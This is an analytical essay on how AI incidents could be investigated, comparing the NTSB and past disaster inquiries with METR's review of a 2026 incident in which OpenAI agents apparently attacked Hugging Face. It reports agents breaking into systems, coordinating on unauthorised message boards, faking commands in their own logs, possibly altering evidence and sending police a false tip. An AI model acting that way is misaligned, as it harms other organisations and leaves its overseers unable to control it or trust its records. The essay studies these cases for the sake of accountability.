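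Other governments are trying a broader approach. A French-led declaration, the Paris call, commits its signatories to early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, which matters because they would hold the evidence. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the companies agreed to shut down systems that go wrong. But the declaration is voluntary, and the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed it.

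Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the US and China might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. They could model these on the practice of the Cold War navies. Specialists from both countries could meet every year to review public incidents, such as those at Hugging Face and the State Department, and discuss when each side would have wanted a call. Between meetings, duty officers could exchange test messages at random hours and record how long each reply took.

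## Investigating afterwards and making the lessons hold

After an accident, the company involved usually knows the most about what happened and has the most to lose from a full account. Outside investigators therefore need access to the evidence, legal power to obtain it from people unwilling to share it, and technical staff who can understand it. They also need to be independent of the company and of its regulator, whose own mistakes may be among the causes. They need to keep finding causes separate from assigning blame, because people who expect a lawsuit or a prosecution say as little as possible.

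### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, largely has all five. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the aviation regulator, the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent so that it could criticise the department. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

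The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 staff, some of whom are always ready to leave for a crash site. They can take away wreckage, copy company records, order tests and issue subpoenas. Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash, so investigators rarely have to rely on people's memories alone. The NTSB usually publishes the first facts within about a month and a final report in one to two years. It can issue urgent recommendations in the meantime.

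The final report names a "probable cause", but US law bars anyone from using the report in a lawsuit for damages. Courts can still see the facts investigators collected, so victims can sue.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to change anything, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80 per cent of over 15,000 recommendations, though sometimes very slowly. Because the board is permanent, it can keep pressing for a change decades after a temporary commission would have disbanded. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, it began asking for equipment that stops trains automatically. Congress required the equipment in 2008, after 25 people died in a crash in California, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

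### Manufacturers inside the investigation

Investigators often need help from the people who designed the aircraft. The NTSB therefore admits manufacturers, airlines and unions to an investigation as "parties", but not victims' families. The FAA takes part by right. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, but they lend specialists who work under the board's direction and see the evidence as it comes in. The parties may propose findings, but they don't write the analysis.

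The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows the benefit and the risk of having a manufacturer take part. The plane, a Boeing 737, dived into the ground near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators suspected a valve that controlled the rudder, and in 1996 they made it jam by chilling it and pumping hot fluid into it. A Boeing engineer studying the test data then noticed that a jam could push the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's pedal. But Boeing argued in its submission that nothing proved this had happened on Flight 427, and that the pilot might have pressed the wrong pedal. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely reversed, and the FAA later ordered a redesign. Investigators might have missed the fault without Boeing's help, but the report might have blamed the pilot if Boeing had been in charge.

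Critics object that the parties are often the companies that victims' families will sue. A RAND study for the NTSB, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 1999), found that this conflict of interest could compromise an investigation. It recommended that the board draw more on independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

The NTSB can also discipline a party. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 over Oregon. That June the board stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing because the company had discussed the case with reporters. Missing evidence was a harder problem. Boeing could find no record of the factory work in which workers had removed the panel, and the cockpit recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the event. Investigators can't subpoena a record that nobody made or kept,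 so rules about logs matter as much to them as their legal powers.

### Three inquiries and what became of their advice

Governments often respond to a disaster by setting up a temporary commission. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. Congress gave it subpoena power, and it reported within seven months. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse, and that the main problems were in training, management and the regulator's attitudes.

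The industry and the NRC carried out much of the commission's practical advice. Training improved, the disaster agency FEMA took over the planning for areas outside the plants, and the utilities founded INPO. The commission also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chair more power.

Japan's parliament created its own commission to investigate the Fukushima accident, the first of its kind in the country. Its chair was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the national science council. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and could ask parliament to compel evidence. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both the regulator and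 TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulator didn't make TEPCO fix this.

The commission still depended on TEPCO in some respects. When members wanted to inspect a cooling system inside reactor 1's building, a company official told them the building was completely dark, and they gave up the visit. In fact there was some light. A later review commissioned by TEPCO concluded that this was an honest mistake.

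Japan opened a new regulator, separate from the ministry, that September. Parliament had passed the law creating it two weeks before the commission's report came out, so the report did not prompt it. The commission also proposed close parliamentary supervision of the new regulator and a permanent system for independent inquiries. Parliament set up a committee in 2013, but Kurokawa has complained for years that it did little with most of the advice.

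His foreword to the English edition also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected that blaming a culture lets individuals escape responsibility. Separating causes from blame helps get people to talk, but if investigators don't name the decisions and who made them, nobody knows what to correct.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO's member states requested in 2020, was in a weaker position. The WHO's director-general chose its two leaders, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, and the panel couldn't compel any government to answer. Its May 2021 report still found that the WHO could have declared an emergency a week earlier and that most member states then wasted February 2020.

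The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak and send experts to the site without waiting for a government's approval. It also proposed a council of national leaders, a treaty, and $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness. The World Bank opened a fund in 2022 that raised roughly $2 billion in its first two years. Governments adopted a treaty in May 2025 but postponed the part on sharing samples of dangerous microbes, and countries couldn't sign the treaty until that part was agreed. They never created the council, and the WHO still needs a country's consent to send in experts.

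In these three cases, advice fared best when somebody could carry it out alone and had a reason to want it, as the American utilities did. Advice that would have reduced its recipients' power mostly failed. Three cases are a small sample, but AI developers and governments would have the same reasons to resist such advice.

### When the money goes

Preparedness also costs money every year, and budgets tend to shrink as memories fade. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the US government began giving states large grants to prepare for health emergencies. According to figures from Trust for America's Health, a public health group, the main grant fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. A similar grant for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million. Inflation made the real cuts larger. Some decline was reasonable, since states had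 to buy certain equipment only once, but they have to pay for staff and training every year.

Voters give politicians little reason to resist these cuts. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with county-level results in US presidential elections. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though it estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

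The NRC is partly protected from this cycle because it recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. An AI investigation board could also be funded by compulsory fees on developers, so that none of them could punish it by withdrawing support.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 called for a review board modeled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with 15 part-time members from government and industry.

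Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Its most important report, published in April 2024, examined Microsoft's role in a 2023 intrusion, in which Chinese intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for.

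The board called the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that the company didn't know how the intruders had got the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and later realised it had no evidence for part of it, but corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft then tied part of its executives' pay to security, and its president told Congress the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

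This was a considerable success for a board that had no power to demand documents. But Microsoft had cooperated, and a company with more to hide might have refused. Some board members also worked for Microsoft's competitors. The deputy chair, from Google, recused herself from the Microsoft review, which resolved her conflict of interest but left the board without her expertise.

DHS drafted a law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), that would have written the board into statute and given it a limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't pass it. A Senate committee examined the board's record at a hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), and the following month DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that the board needed better tools and a better structure to mature.

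On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation inside US telephone companies, and never published its findings. Because an executive order had created the board within the department, a departmental memo was enough to dismiss its members without accusing them of bad work. Abolishing the National Transportation Safety Board would take an act of Congress, although a president can still try to dismiss individual members.

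### METR at OpenAI

With no such board in place, OpenAI chose who would investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026, and three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices. According to Greenblatt, they had seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was worth asking, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer.

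The researchers received free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, but no payment. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. Their work did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's network, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

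The investigators' findings depended on how much access they had. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them, they worked out that most of the activity in the attack was missing. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated that they had roughly 30 per cent of it, and invited them back. On the third visit it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, which brought their coverage of activity on the message board to more than 90 per cent. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked some of the commands in their own records, so a report based on the first two days alone would have omitted this.

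The faking was small in scale, but it affected roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. Before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the cluster that stored them. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out. Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident may have to consider whether the system they are studying altered the evidence.

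Transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One copy described an agent's malicious change to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. A second copy, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate lying, but doubt they would have caught it. A model from another developer would have been better for at least part of the work.

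OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text discloses. They also acknowledge that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes the report more credible. But the NTSB doesn't face the same pressure when it investigates Boeing, because it doesn't depend on the company's invitation.

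In October Anthropic offered METR better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff. They may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

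These terms largely solve the problem of access at one company, but they don't give METR legal powers, and the company can presumably withdraw the access. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for this work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that it has used access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. The article also reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail in a separate METR study that November of how fast the company's research was speeding up.

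### Two bills for a permanent board

Members of both parties want a public body to do this work. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* for the House bill, and on Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, for Markey's.

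| Need | NTSB | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Wreckage, recorders and company records | Rules on access to information | Information relevant to the investigation |
| Legal power | Subpoenas, entry and testing | None reported | Subpoenas |
| Technical staff | About 400 staff, including crash specialists | None described; a companion bill would bring AI specialists into CISA | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts |
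| Distance | Independent of the transport department | Inside CISA | Independent, but coordinates with the commerce secretary |
| Causes apart from blame | Courts can't use its reports in damages cases | Reviews assign no liability | Reviews assign no fault or liability |

The ROOT CAUSE Act is strongest in how it handles blame, though the two accounts differ on how much protection it would give. Infosecurity Magazine writes that reviews would not assign liability, while ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability because of the findings, which is a much broader protection.

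Its main weakness is the lack of any reported power to compel evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board managed without that power when Microsoft cooperated, but the July attack is a harder case because OpenAI held almost all the evidence of what the agents did. Putting the board inside CISA is also unwise. CISA helped write the October practices for AI agents and will receive the mandatory cyber incident reports, so the board might have to investigate whether CISA gave poor advice or overlooked a report. The NTSB left the transport department to avoid this kind of conflict.

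The House bill would let the board open an investigation only by majority vote, under published criteria. This saves effort but lets members avoid an embarrassing case. The NTSB has less choice, because the law requires an investigation of every civil aviation accident in the country. A better rule would make some investigations automatic, for example whenever a developer's agents break into another organisation's systems.

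Markey's board more closely resembles the NTSB. Like the NTSB, it would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It would also study near misses, and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a voluntary system for reporting them anonymously. But both bills are about cyber incidents, so it is unclear whether either board could investigate an AI agent that sent the police a false tip.

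Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses and has to start again. House Democrats have signalled that they intend to investigate AI companies themselves (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Congressional committees have subpoena power, but their hearings usually focus on who was at fault.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, suggests a temporary commission that would make its first report in six months. She cites the 9/11 Commission and an earlier commission on the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. A commission could help Congress decide what the government's role should be, as Baird intends, but it would be a poor substitute for a permanent board. Incidents will continue after the commission has reported, and nobody would be left to follow up on its advice.

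### When the same model behaves differently

Investigators like to test a theory by reproducing the failure, as they did with the 737's valve. This is harder with an AI model because it normally chooses each piece of text partly at random. The same model with the same instructions may break into a server on one run and give up on the next.

Turning off a model's randomness doesn't always make its answers repeatable. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changed how it rounded numbers. When they rewrote the code to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An agent's surroundings also vary, because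 web pages change and hundreds of agents never send their messages in exactly the same order twice.

A failed replay therefore proves little by itself. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 100 runs, investigators who replay the incident 100 times have about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would need 299 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, a developer that runs a corrected model 20 times without trouble has only weak evidence that it has fixed a rare failure.

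Some parts of the July incident would probably be easy to reproduce. On 8 July agents set up two message boards within about five hours, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. The attack on Hugging Face depended more on chance, because it began when one agent happened to find working credentials. Investigators could reasonably say that the training and the test made unauthorised cooperation likely, without claiming that a second run would have led to an attack on the same company.

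If the records are complete, investigators may be able to study an agent's decision without replaying the whole incident. They can restore the agent's transcript to the moment before the decision, such as whether to use a stolen password, and have the model continue from there several hundred times. They can then remove one detail, such as another agent's message of encouragement, and see whether the model uses the password less often. However, the model may behave differently if something in the restored transcript suggests it is being tested, and one agent's decision doesn't explain what a group of 700 agents will do.

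An investigation also requires the original model, the software around it and complete records. OpenAI had good safety reasons for locking its model away, but METR's researchers couldn't use it to test any of their explanations. An investigation law could require developers to keep a sealed copy of the model that investigators can run on isolated machines. Neither Infosecurity Magazine's account of the ROOT CAUSE Act nor Johnson's account of Markey's bill mentions this requirement.
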